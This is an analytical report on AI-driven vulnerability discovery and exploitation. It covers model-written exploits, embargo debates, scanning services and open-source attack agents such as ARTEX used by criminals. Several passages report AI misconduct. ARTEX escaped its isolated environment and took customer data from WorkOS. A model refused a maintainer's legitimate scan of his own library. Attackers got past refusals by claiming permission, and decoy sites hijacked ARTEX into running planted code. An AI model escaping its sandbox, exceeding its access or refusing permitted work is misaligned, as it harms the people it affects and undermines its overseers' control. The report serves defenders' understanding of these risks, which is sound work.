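A patch is a much better hint than a description because it shows which lines were wrong. In their N-day test, Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to write privilege escalation exploits, which turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine, for 40 Linux flaws it had selected. It succeeded on more than half. For the two exploits the post describes in detail, the model started with only a CVE number and the patch's reference number. One took half a day and cost under $1,000. The other, which combined two flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

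The model had chosen those flaws itself, so its success rate on the full list was lower. The flaws were also old enough that it might have read about some of them in training. A follow-up by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, addressed this by including 21 Windows kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. For each flaw, the model received what an attacker would have on the day of the patch: the old and new versions of the program, a comparison of the two, and Microsoft's advisory, but not the source code.

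Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours and built eight complete exploits, for about $2,000 each on average. Opus 4.8, a publicly available Anthropic model, triggered 15 but completed no exploits, even with its safeguards turned off. Ordinary models can now recognise a flaw from its patch, but exploiting a difficult one still required the strongest model in the test.

Xiao and colleagues also tested 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, a closer match to Madhavapeddy's situation. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so these patches were visible a median of 19 days before users received them, though Mozilla withheld its explanation of the flaws. The researchers gave Mythos Preview the changed code, the component's name and the severity rating, but not the advisory or the original bug report. With that information, it wrote its first working exploit in just under an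 hour and eight within about 12 hours. As in the earlier Firefox experiment, these attacks ran against a test version of the engine, not a complete browser.

### Write-ups as material for models

A write-up can also help an attacker who has never read it. Models' training data includes public accounts of how people exploited particular flaws, and an agent with internet access can look up such accounts while it works. Carlini and colleagues note that when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to other people's published walkthroughs.

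They don't report how much the walkthroughs helped. They doubt that memory explains the two exploits they describe, since the model wrote equally sophisticated ones for previously unknown flaws. The Windows results support this view, because the training data could not have included any account of those flaws. But the model could still have learned its general techniques from write-ups of older flaws. Testing this would require training the same model with and without those write-ups.

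If a walkthrough explains a technique that works on many flaws, the age of the patch is a poor guide to which details are safe to publish, because a model may learn the technique. Carlini and colleagues gave the age of the patches as a reason for printing their walkthroughs. That reason addresses the danger to machines with those flaws, but not what a future model might learn from the text.

### Could a prompt leak an embargoed flaw?

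Maintainers also disclose embargoed flaws to AI companies when they use AI services to write patches and advisories. On 28 April 2026, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Jeremy Stanley (2026) asked oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security, whether services that train on those prompts could reveal the flaws to other customers.

Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) replied that maintainers should assume using a cloud service breaks the embargo. If many maintainers used these services this way, the services would hold details of so many unpatched flaws that attackers would try to break into them. Running a model on the maintainer's own computer avoids the problem. This advice is awkward for overloaded projects. Jeffrey Walton (2026) pointed to Anthropic's suggestion that defenders use models to sort bug reports and draft patches, which for most people means sending the details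 to a cloud service.

Greg Dahlman (2026) was less concerned about leaks through training than about coding tools that can read a user's files without asking. The private oss-security lists allow embargoes of at most 14 days, far less than it takes to train a new model, and even 90 days is probably too short for training leaks to be the main worry. The next day, Stanley reported that colleagues had defended the status quo because new data takes about six months to reach a public model and some companies promise in business contracts that one customer's information will not reach another. Stanley was not sure that the delay would last or that every company could keep the promise.

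Both sides based their arguments on how the services work rather than on a known leak. Dahlman has the stronger argument about training for now, because a flaw will usually be public before a model trained on the prompt exists. But that delay gives no protection if someone steals the stored prompts.

Bachmeyer considered parallel discovery a bigger risk than leaks, because a model that finds a flaw for an honest researcher can find the same flaw for an attacker who asks a similar question. Bachmeyer therefore argued that maintainers should treat flaws found with AI as already public. Clemens Lang (2026) of Red Hat gave some evidence for this, writing that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo. Alan Coopersmith (2026) added in May that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several DNS servers seemed to agree that such embargoes had little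 point.

Dahlman objected that the cost of the discovery matters. A flaw that a small model finds on a desktop computer is likely to turn up again soon, but one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in tokens to find may not. Willy Tarreau (2026) disagreed, arguing that a determined attacker could run a small model several times and that bigger models only find flaws faster. The reproductions by Fort, clearbluejar and Provos support Tarreau's argument for some flaws. But they also produced many false alarms, and all three researchers knew which famous flaws they hoped to find. An attacker without that hint would have to pay for the whole search and sort through the results.

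Opponents of openness also had a practical argument. ROI AI (2026), a vendor, said that publishing reports puts maintainers under time pressure and shows attackers where to look. It added that collecting such public discussions was among its own most effective uses of language models. Bachmeyer answered that secrecy slows repairs. Stanley had seen this happen, and said that the volume of private reports was causing accidental leaks, while a public report would let more people help. Stanley decided to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary, and to be careful with shared AI services when they were.

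Publishing discovery methods probably makes parallel discovery more common, because people who run the same scaffold with the same model on the same project will tend to look in the same places. A write-up that gives both the method and the target therefore weakens the embargo on any flaws already found there but not yet fixed.

### What an announcement gives away

How much a vague description reveals depends on how much code it leaves to search. When Carlini and colleagues announced flaws in every major browser, they left millions of lines to examine. They were more specific about a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps one cloud customer's programs apart from another's. They did not name the project, but they said it was written in a memory-safe language, which normally prevents memory errors, and that the flaw was in one of the operations that bypass this protection.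 Few virtual machine monitors are written in such languages, and some of the languages mark these operations with a keyword. A reader could use these details to draw up a fairly short list of places to look, even though Carlini and colleagues call this a description "in the abstract".

Naming the target usually gives away more than describing the error in general terms. For a small library like cohttp, the name and the kind of error are nearly enough to find the flaw. For an operating system, an agent that knows only the name still has a lot of code to search. Google Project Zero's early notices, which name the affected product before a fix exists, are therefore riskier for small products than for large ones. A commenter on Schneier's post argued that a warning vague enough to be safe would be pointless, which is about right for small programs but too strong for large ones.

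The risk also grows the longer a fix takes. Wiz reported its PHP flaws on 24 August 2026, PHP acknowledged them four weeks later, and the patches came out on 21 October. A hint in August would have given attackers almost two months before the patches. According to Willison (2026), a video helped people develop exploits faster around the October release.

Maintainers can shorten this period by preparing fixes in private and releasing them as soon as they publish the code. Tarreau does part of this by releasing quickly and removing unneeded details from the notes that accompany each change. But distributors, who pass the software on to users, then struggle to tell which changes are urgent. greg k-h replied to that complaint in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* by pointing to an EU law that will require projects to report their security fixes from the end of 2027.

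Some information has to come out in any case, because administrators need the library's name and the first safe version to know what to update. In *CVE-2026-82481*, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, describes the cohttp flaw in one line that gives both and includes the words "directory traversal", another name for path traversal. That line already contained most of the hint that Madhavapeddy had given his agent. When Debian listed the flaw, it had not yet fixed the library in any of its own releases.

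## Do the write-ups help defenders?

The case for publishing a discovery method is that defenders can use it too. Maintainers can scan their own code, other researchers can check whether the method works as claimed, tool builders can improve on it, and organisations can learn which attacks to prepare for. There is good evidence that researchers and tool builders have used published methods in these ways, but much less that maintainers have.

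### Who has reused a published method?

The clearest case of reuse began with Cloudflare, whose network protects millions of websites and applications. On 18 May, Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described how the company ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's scaffold runs about fifty agents at once, each with a narrow task, such as looking for one kind of flaw in one part of the code. A separate agent tries to disprove each finding, and another checks whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside.

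A developer rebuilt the system from this description within five days. In *audit*, evilsocket calls the result a "from-scratch reimplementation" that runs on an ordinary Claude subscription. By 23 May, 443 GitHub users had bookmarked it and 62 had made their own copies, according to Ecosyste.ms' *audit*. This is fast reuse, but bookmarks and copies don't show that anyone fixed a flaw with the tool or that it works better than the original.

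Cloudflare later released part of the method. In *Build your own vulnerability harness*, Jones, Godoi and Bourzikas published the roughly 450 lines of instructions that the scaffold grew out of. They warn that a single run finds only about half the bugs that several runs would, and mostly the simpler ones. They also explain how Cloudflare merges duplicate findings, judges whether a flaw matters in its live systems and tests each patch. These stages help defenders much more than attackers, who may need only one working flaw and have nothing to patch.

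There seems to be no public account of a maintainer who took someone else's published method, ran it on their own project and fixed what it found. Galea Curmi and Wilde came close when they ran the open-source scanner DeepSec on a real product, but they did so to compare models and prompts.

Such reuse could easily go unrecorded, though. In May, Anthropic created a public repository, *defending-code-reference-harness* (2026), with tools for scanning code, sorting the findings and patching them. In binyu's forum thread *Anthropic's open-source framework for AI-powered vulnerability discovery*, a commenter compared such tools to the jigs that woodworkers build for their own workshops, and advised looking at the published version for ideas, then asking a model to build one that suits your own work. A maintainer who did this would have no particular reason to say where the ideas came from.

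Checks by other researchers are much better documented. Fort, clearbluejar and Provos all tested Anthropic's claims with other models. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three public models the files that contained six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found two, Opus 4.7 found one and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. The models already had the right files, so they failed at analysing the code rather than finding it. The paper concludes that the public evidence does not yet separate the effect of the model's ability from the effects of the scaffold and the search budget. This matters to defenders deciding which of the three to spend money on.

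Researchers can only check what developers reveal. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, complained that two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's abilities, only 27 of the 1,611 entries in its public record of findings included any details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but this meant outsiders had to take most of the results on trust.

Organisations have also changed their plans because of what they learned about Mythos Preview. Cloudflare reports that more than one security team it spoke to now aims to install a fix within two hours of a flaw's publication. Cloudflare thinks this is a mistake where testing takes a day, because skipping the tests may introduce a worse bug. It recommends extra defences that keep attackers from reaching a flaw and limit the damage if they do. However, these teams were responding to news of what the model could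 do, and they could have made the same decision without knowing about the scaffold.

### Should a bug report include the prompt?

Maintainers can also learn about a discovery method from individual bug reports. Mikaël Barbero makes the case for this in the Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!* The foundation hosts open-source projects. Barbero proposes that anyone who reports a flaw found with AI should include:

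- the prompt, and the model's name and version;
- how much context the model had, and which version of the software it examined;
- the tools it could use;
- the effort spent, including the number of runs and retries;
- whether anyone verified the finding independently of the model's reasoning.

The model's own report would come with these as a summary.

Barbero's main reason is that the finished report is no longer the best evidence of how someone found the flaw. When a person did the work, the steps to reproduce the flaw summarized the investigation. An agent's report is polished and can leave out failed attempts and present guesses as facts. The prompt shows whether the agent was investigating something specific or had been told to keep going until something looked plausible. This helps maintainers, who are short of time, decide how seriously to take a report before they spend an afternoon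 on it.

The proposal is sensible, but Barbero goes too far in calling the prompt "the new reproduction step". The same prompt can find a flaw on one run and miss it on the next, as clearbluejar's repeated runs showed. An input that triggers the flaw is much stronger evidence. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation says a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer" because the engineer can verify it right away. The prompt is probably most useful for flaws that are hard to demonstrate this way, and for deciding which reports to open first. Even then, a dishonest reporter could make up the prompt. Nobody seems to have measured whether maintainers who receive prompts sort their reports faster.

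Including the prompt adds almost no security risk as long as the report stays private, because the maintainer is already learning about the flaw. The risk arises if the project publishes the report after the fix. The software version, the number of runs and the verification would still be of little use to an attacker, but the prompt would work on other code. Galea Curmi and Wilde's results suggest that people with weaker models might gain the most from it. A prompt that names a component and a type of error could also lead an attacker to similar flaws nearby.

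A reasonable compromise would be to send the maintainer everything and leave the prompt out of the public write-up, at least until the maintainer has looked for similar flaws. This would make it harder for outsiders to judge how much of the discovery was the model's own work, but it wouldn't stop the maintainer from fixing the bug.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in a month. It also confirmed a figure from the press, that maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Those 530 came from Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whereas the partners were mostly examining their own code, so the 75 patches should not be compared with the 10,000 vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave no total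 for the flaws its partners had fixed, though Mozilla alone had fixed 271 in one version of Firefox.

The counts for all severities are also easy to confuse with those for serious flaws. Cimpanu (2026), in *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, wrote that almost 100 of the serious flaws had patches. But Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the figures at the time from Anthropic's public tally of its open-source findings, which showed 97 patches for flaws of every severity. Anthropic (2026) last updated that dashboard on 2 November.

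| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled in just over five months, but the number without one tripled. Some of the reports are probably mistaken, since 3,225 of the 5,087 went to maintainers without independent human review.

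In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: many reports were still within the 90-day disclosure period, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The November figures suggest that the first reason explained only a small part of the low number. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, more than 900 of those early reports would still have no known patch after five months. The true number may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic has since removed many duplicates from its totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). It could also be higher, because some of the 629 patches were surely for later reports.

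Like patching, reporting findings to maintainers and getting responses can be slow. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but only 1,862 of these had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were already known or not worth fixing, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many others. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports they received, leaving more than a quarter unanswered.

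Finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody acts on it. An attacker can exploit an unpatched flaw just as easily after a defender has found it, and the report is one more document that could leak. Sorting reports also takes time that maintainers could spend on fixes. Knowing about flaws lets defenders fix the worst ones first or turn off affected features, but only if they have time. Cimpanu warned in May that the flood of AI-written reports could soon delay patches. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people for finding flaws in open-source software, had been paused since March because of the influx.

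AI models can speed up repairs when the organisation has people to check the fixes. Anthropic says that in the first three weeks of its code-scanning product, Claude Security, companies used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. It attributes the difference from the 75 open-source patches largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source volunteers handle reports from outside. The comparison is also uneven because the 2,100 include less serious flaws.

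Without such checks, automatic repair is risky. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex flaws (*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did. Newer models may do better, and these were hard cases. But a few model-written patches to Cloudflare's own code also fixed the original bug and quietly broke something else. Cloudflare now requires a person to approve every fix.

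Cloudflare's experience also shows that much fixing remains even after good filtering. Its discovery scaffold produced 20,799 candidates, of which about 12,000 passed validation. After adding findings from another scaffold and removing duplicates and low-risk cases, Cloudflare still had 7,245 findings for its engineers to deal with. For a typical repository, Jones and colleagues estimate five days for the most urgent fixes to reach live systems and 15 to 20 for the others, but a volunteer with a day job would need much longer.

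### What small projects lack

A published method can also depend on models and budgets that a small project does not have. Cloudflare runs 50 to 200 agents in parallel and divides its budget among repositories. In binyu's thread, Willison guessed that a run of Anthropic's public scaffold would cost hundreds of dollars with Opus and thousands with Mythos. A model can refuse the work too, as Claude Fable did when Madhavapeddy asked it to examine his own library.

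A maintainer could instead run an open-weight model locally. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) tested this with twelve configurations of one scaffold, each of which tried three times to reproduce ten known flaws. Models with fewer than 27 billion parameters solved none of the tasks that separated strong configurations from weak ones, but the paper finds that the larger local models are already useful. Almost every run named the faulty function and the missing check, but many could not build the exact input file that triggers the flaw. In those cases, the maintainer has only a plausible suspicion to check by hand.

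Small projects probably shouldn't wait for better models. The Open Source Security Foundation, a Linux Foundation body, published a free guide in October that covers the process from preparation to release. OpenSSF (2026) recommends starting with a short prompt to a reasonably good model, with a hint about where to look. Maintainers are well placed to give that hint because they know their code. The guide also advises finding flaws and confirming them in separate steps, since an agent that does both at once often dismisses real ones.

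Cloudflare's experience supports this advice. Other frontier models in its scaffold found a fair number of the same bugs as Mythos Preview, but usually failed to combine them into a complete attack. That is a serious limitation for an attacker, but a maintainer can often fix a bug without a complete attack. Many small projects are probably held back more by lack of time than by lack of access to the best model.

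### Running the method for maintainers

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (8 October 2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects for free with the company's strongest models. Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months but could review only about 6,000 by hand, so projects that join receive the model's reports without human review. The reports explain how to reproduce each flaw and sometimes propose a patch.

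Before the launch, professional security testers assessed 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical, across 48 projects. According to Pogorelec, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. This is a far better record than the reports that overwhelmed curl had, but it doesn't show how reliable the less serious findings are. Anthropic also warns that reports can overstate severity or be wrong about what a project is meant to protect against.

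In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving these reports as the maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs. pancake works on it mostly alone and as a hobby. Two weeks after applying, pancake received 372 reports in one email, tested every one and found no false positives. These came on top of the bugs found earlier in the year through OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which pancake had already fixed. pancake gives much of the credit to Anthropic's private scaffold, which builds the program, runs it and verifies each finding.

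pancake's employer provided two weeks of working time for the repairs, and pancake fixed about 200 of the flaws in four days with the help of several AI agents. Anthropic's proposed patches often needed rework because they treated a symptom, overlooked a design decision or left similar bugs nearby. Following up on one report could uncover four more bugs, and the original 372 eventually grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates. The scanner worked extremely well here, but few hobby projects have an employer willing to pay for the repairs.

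Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, objects that Anthropic has solved its own problem by passing the work of sorting reports to maintainers, and that this solves the maintainers' problem only if they have enough time. The criticism is fair, although the service is voluntary and projects can pause it or leave. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* states that the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Unreviewed findings have no 90-day deadline unless Anthropic later validates one and starts the countdown. This gives maintainers more time but removes some of the pressure to fix a flaw that an attacker could find independently.

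Running a method for maintainers has two big advantages over publishing it. Anthropic supplies the model, the computing and a tested scaffold, so maintainers don't need their own. The findings also go only to people who can fix the flaws, and attackers learn neither the flaws nor the details of the scaffold. But outsiders can't inspect or improve a private scaffold, and maintainers depend on Anthropic to keep offering the service.

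Anthropic also chooses which projects to admit. It accepts established open-source projects that matter for infrastructure and users' security, and typically turns away new ones. A published method has no entry requirement, and a company can use it on code it does not want to make public. A small project that Anthropic rejects can use one too, but it must pay for the search as well as fix the flaws.

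## Have attackers used published AI agents?

Attackers can download published tools as easily as maintainers can, and in the second half of 2026 many downloaded open-source agents for penetration testing. Penetration testers attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Each agent connects a language model to the programs human testers use and lets the model carry out most of the attack. Criminals and state-backed groups have both used these agents against real organisations. But no public report seems to describe an attacker using a published method for finding new vulnerabilities, such as Anthropic's or Cloudflare's.

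### ARTEX

The best known of these agents is ARTEX, which a developer called Autumn-27 published on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026. According to *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026), the agent was meant for authorised testing, but attackers were using it within weeks.

Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains ARTEX's design. An operator names a target and a goal, and one agent breaks the goal into tasks. Other agents carry out the tasks with security tools and record what they find in a shared graph. Cloudflare's scaffold also divides work among agents, but its agents read source code, while ARTEX's attack live systems. ARTEX can use many language models and needs little human input once it has started.

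Zorz summarises what several security teams saw. Microsoft found that attackers had been using ARTEX since August to search public code for passwords and keys that developers had accidentally left in it. In one case, an agent went from searching to stealing data in five minutes. On 7 October, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that someone, probably seeking money, had used ARTEX to breach a South Korean finance company.

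State-backed groups also used ARTEX. Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, used it when compromising a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise. The group also tried to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. Vapor Panda, which CrowdStrike links to China, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, mostly government and defence bodies, in 11 days. A person steered the agents at the most important decisions.

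Most of these figures count attempts, and nobody has published a total for successful break-ins. In one series of attacks, intruders stole the personal details of about 67,000 people from financial companies in South Korea, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026).

The FBI issued a warning about ARTEX on 13 November. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that some intruders had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged, administrator-level access in less than three hours. The FBI said the tool lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets at once. It also found that attackers mostly ran ARTEX on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These models are cheap, and the FBI saw no sign that they refused work described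 as penetration testing. Stricter safeguards on American models would therefore not have stopped most of these attackers.

Some attackers don't pay for the model. Amazon found groups that used ARTEX to steal customers' keys for AI services, then used the stolen accounts to run more attacks. A published estimate of what a search costs may therefore deter attackers less than it deters a small open-source project, which has to pay for its own searches.

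ARTEX can also do damage when nobody intends an attack. A researcher was using it to test AI models when the agent escaped its isolated environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, which provides a platform for software developers. The researcher deleted the customer data the agent had taken. WorkOS acknowledged its own security failings and now uses ARTEX to test its internet-facing systems.

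John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) that autonomous attacks produce a lot of suspicious activity, which may make them easier to detect. But an attacker can still succeed by stealing something valuable before the defenders respond.

### CyberStrikeAI, Cairn, PentAGI and HexStrike AI

CyberStrikeAI is another open-source penetration testing agent. The security company TrendAI found it on one of three servers that attackers targeting Japanese organisations had left exposed. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that the tool divided the attack among 44 agents, from the first survey of a target to the final report. In a short period in October, the agents tested suspected weaknesses at 19 or more organisations, at least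 16 of them in Japan. TrendAI calls this "validation activity", which does not necessarily mean that the attackers broke into all 19.

The other two servers belonged to operations in which people did more of the work. One attacker used a language model to speed up planning and tool building, and got into a mapping server that still had its default password. The other, who was experienced, used AI only to write tools and scripts, and targeted network equipment through published vulnerabilities and passwords in configuration files. TrendAI concluded that AI had given attackers a larger workforce but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

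The Chinese security company ThreatBook had bought CyberStrikeAI in late September, shortly before the Japanese campaign. About two months later it ended the open-source version because of the abuse, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). By then, the security company Kaspersky had described another campaign, against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI after breaking in, and went on to take control of entire networks. Users were told on the project's front page to test only systems they owned or had permission to test, but this had little effect on people who were already breaking the law.

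Google's reports cover the wider group of tools. In September 2026, its threat analysts said the most advanced attackers were beginning to move from simple prompts to agents. By 30 October, staff at Google and its incident response firm Mandiant had seen enough intrusions of this kind to publish defensive advice in *ARTEX and Friends* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026). *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), published on 16 November, reports that attackers are increasingly deploying autonomous frameworks of several agents. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) explains that they do so to speed up multi-step intrusions.

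Sabin reports that Google found hackers using Cairn, one of these frameworks, in an intrusion into the US aerospace sector. The security company Palo Alto Networks linked Cairn to Chinese-speaking hackers, who carried out 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September.

The public evidence about PentAGI is weaker. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) reports that Google has noted hackers using it. Italian and Swiss authorities named it in warnings in November. Cisco Talos found more than 700 copies of PentAGI reachable on the internet, but that number includes copies run for any purpose.

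An earlier case involves HexStrike AI, released in 2025, which connects security tools to general-purpose coding assistants. That September, the security firm Check Point described posts on criminal forums by people who said they were using it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix network equipment. These posts are much weaker evidence than the logs and servers that investigators recovered in 2026, but they show that attackers were interested in published agents almost a year before ARTEX.

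### Can a developer take a tool back?

ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI provide a rough test of whether publication can be reversed. Autumn-27 removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report. In a statement quoted by Cox, Autumn-27 denied any link to the attacks, called them "entirely counter to my original intent" and said the project would become closed source.

By that time, GitHub users had made more than 12,000 forks, which are copies of a project that their owners can change and share. An English translation appeared on GitHub on the day of the removal. By 24 November, the translation had more than 6,900 forks, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Cox also spoke to several people who were distributing the code. The FBI says ARTEX continues to spread through forks, archived copies and a commercial version.

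Researchers at the security firm Intezer tried to measure this spread by counting consoles, the web pages through which operators control ARTEX. All copies of ARTEX show the same browser icon, so they are easy to recognise in internet scans. Between 1 June and 24 November, the researchers found 8,427 exposed consoles, each at a different IP address. 7,596 of them first appeared after the code was no longer on GitHub.

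The removal clearly did not stop ARTEX from spreading. It's much less clear that the removal increased the spread, as the article suggests when it says "the opposite happened". Only 831 of the consoles appeared before the removal, but use of ARTEX was already growing fast by then. Fewer than 10 new consoles a week appeared in August, so nearly 800 of the 831 must have appeared in September and the first week of October.

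Many more people also learned of ARTEX from CrowdStrike's report and the news coverage that followed. The removal and the publicity came at almost the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. ARTEX might have spread even faster if the original had stayed online.

The English translation cannot explain most of the growth either. Only 19% of the consoles with a readable title used English, while 80% used Chinese, the language of the original. Most of the new consoles therefore probably ran copies of the code that Autumn-27 had tried to withdraw, or tools built from it.

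Withdrawing the code ended Autumn-27's updates, but other people have continued the work. The security company ReversingLabs analysed 184 versions from 11 forks. Some forks have new names, such as ScopeWeaver. Withdrawing the code earlier, in August, might have achieved more, since few people were running the tool then, but it would also have failed if one person had kept a copy and shared it later.

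CyberStrikeAI had over 1,300 forks before ThreatBook removed it, and independent copies stayed available afterwards. ThreatBook sensibly told users to question the safety of these copies, and doubts about hidden malicious code may put off some attackers. It is too early to say whether use of CyberStrikeAI has fallen. The record so far suggests that developers have to decide before release whether a tool is too dangerous to share, because they can't rely on withdrawing it later.

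Open code has helped defenders as well. Three security teams studied ARTEX and found that the systems it attacks can attack it back. One of them, the security company NebuSec, built decoy websites and sent unmodified copies of ARTEX to scan them. In 33 of 36 runs, the agent ran NebuSec's planted code inside the container that holds the operator's passwords and keys. NebuSec chose the scenarios, so the success rate against real attackers could be much lower. But another team, Café Security Research, found the same weakness just by reading the published source code.

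### Consoles are not attackers

The consoles are evidence that the code spread, but they don't show how many people used it to attack anyone. Many belong to security researchers and to red teams, which organisations hire to imitate attackers. Some of these people presumably installed ARTEX because they had read about the attacks, so publicity can raise the count even if the number of attackers stays the same.

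Counting IP addresses also inflates the total, because a console that moves to a new server counts twice. The median console stayed reachable for eight days. An operator who moved to a new server every eight days from the removal until 24 November would have added about six consoles to the count. But scans miss consoles behind firewalls, which lowers the total, and a careful attacker is more likely than a researcher to hide one.

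A scan's date and length also affect the count, as the published figures for ARTEX show. The first count comes from the internet-scanning company Censys (Lake, 2026, *ARTEX*).

| Who counted | What the figure covers | Exposed consoles |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | Detected by 5 November | 1,465 |
| Censys, cited by the FBI | Detected by 13 November | More than 1,600 |
| Intezer | Online in the week to 24 November | About 4,200 |
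| Intezer | Every console seen from 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 |

The last figure is twice the one above it because it includes every console that had already disappeared. Growth in November may explain part of the gap between Censys's figures and Intezer's, but the companies also scan the internet in different ways. Intezer's totals are hard to compare between tools, because PentAGI and Cairn were online before the period it covered and any of their consoles that had gone by June are left out.

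In Censys's data, at least a tenth of the exposed copies ran alongside other malicious tools, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. This gives some idea of how many copies attackers run, but the true share could be lower, because red teams use many of the same tools as criminals, or higher, because a criminal may run ARTEX alone.

### What attackers ask AI to do

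Logs of attackers' own prompts are better evidence of how they use AI. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published an analysis of prompt logs, instruction files and other traces that people left behind while using AI coding tools. Much of what they asked for was ordinary technical work with a criminal purpose, such as writing code, repairing servers, organising stolen data and explaining why something had stopped working.

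One person with little understanding of programming got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, apparently from nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The model objected only after it had supplied the basic tool. Another person, whose work may partly have been legitimate testing, had a model try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, but none worked.

A French-speaking attacker did better by starting from exploits that researchers had published for React2Shell, a vulnerability in software that many websites use. The attacker used AI to collect this research and turn an exploit into a system that searched for vulnerable websites and stole passwords and keys from them. The target list contained 9,180 machines, and the recovered files included data from 54 targets. Talos found no sign that the attacker could have discovered the flaw or written the original exploit.

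Refusals did not stop many of these people. Often they said they had permission, and the model complied. When one attacker's model refused, the attacker switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. Madhavapeddy, the OCaml maintainer, had got around a refusal in the same way for a legitimate reason.

Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices built tools that worked up to a point, but they could not tell what was wrong with them or improve them. Skilled users built highly effective attack platforms. This qualifies the FBI's statement that ARTEX enables people with minimal expertise to run complex attacks, but does not contradict it, because a finished tool such as ARTEX already contains design decisions that a novice would get wrong. The novice still has to recognise when the agent is wasting time and know what to do with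 the access it gains.

Talos's sample probably underrepresents the most careful attackers, because it includes only people who left their logs where investigators could find them.

### Has anyone used a published discovery method?

In Talos's analysis, React2Shell is the best-documented case of an attacker using AI to build on published security research. But that research covered one known flaw and how to exploit it, so the attacker did not need a method for finding new flaws.

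In the spring of 2026, Google's threat analysts for the first time identified a criminal group using a zero-day exploit that they believed AI had helped develop, according to Larsen's *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*. The finding suggests that criminals can use AI to help develop such exploits, but a person might have found the flaw before AI helped write the exploit. Even if AI also found the flaw, the group could have used its own prompts rather than a published agent.

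Talos also mentions skilled users who assembled pipelines of zero-days to disclose or sell. The vulnerability research project it describes in most detail appears to have been legitimate. Its instructions were tailored to one reward programme and included the price of each type of flaw.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that attackers aren't using published discovery methods. An agent that attacks a network leaves traces in the victim's logs, and an ARTEX console can show up in a scan. But someone searching for flaws can download the source code and run the scaffold on a private machine without contacting any victim. If they later use a flaw, investigators may recover the exploit but not the prompts behind it. A scaffold rebuilt from a description, as evilsocket's was from Cloudflare's, may share no code with the original.

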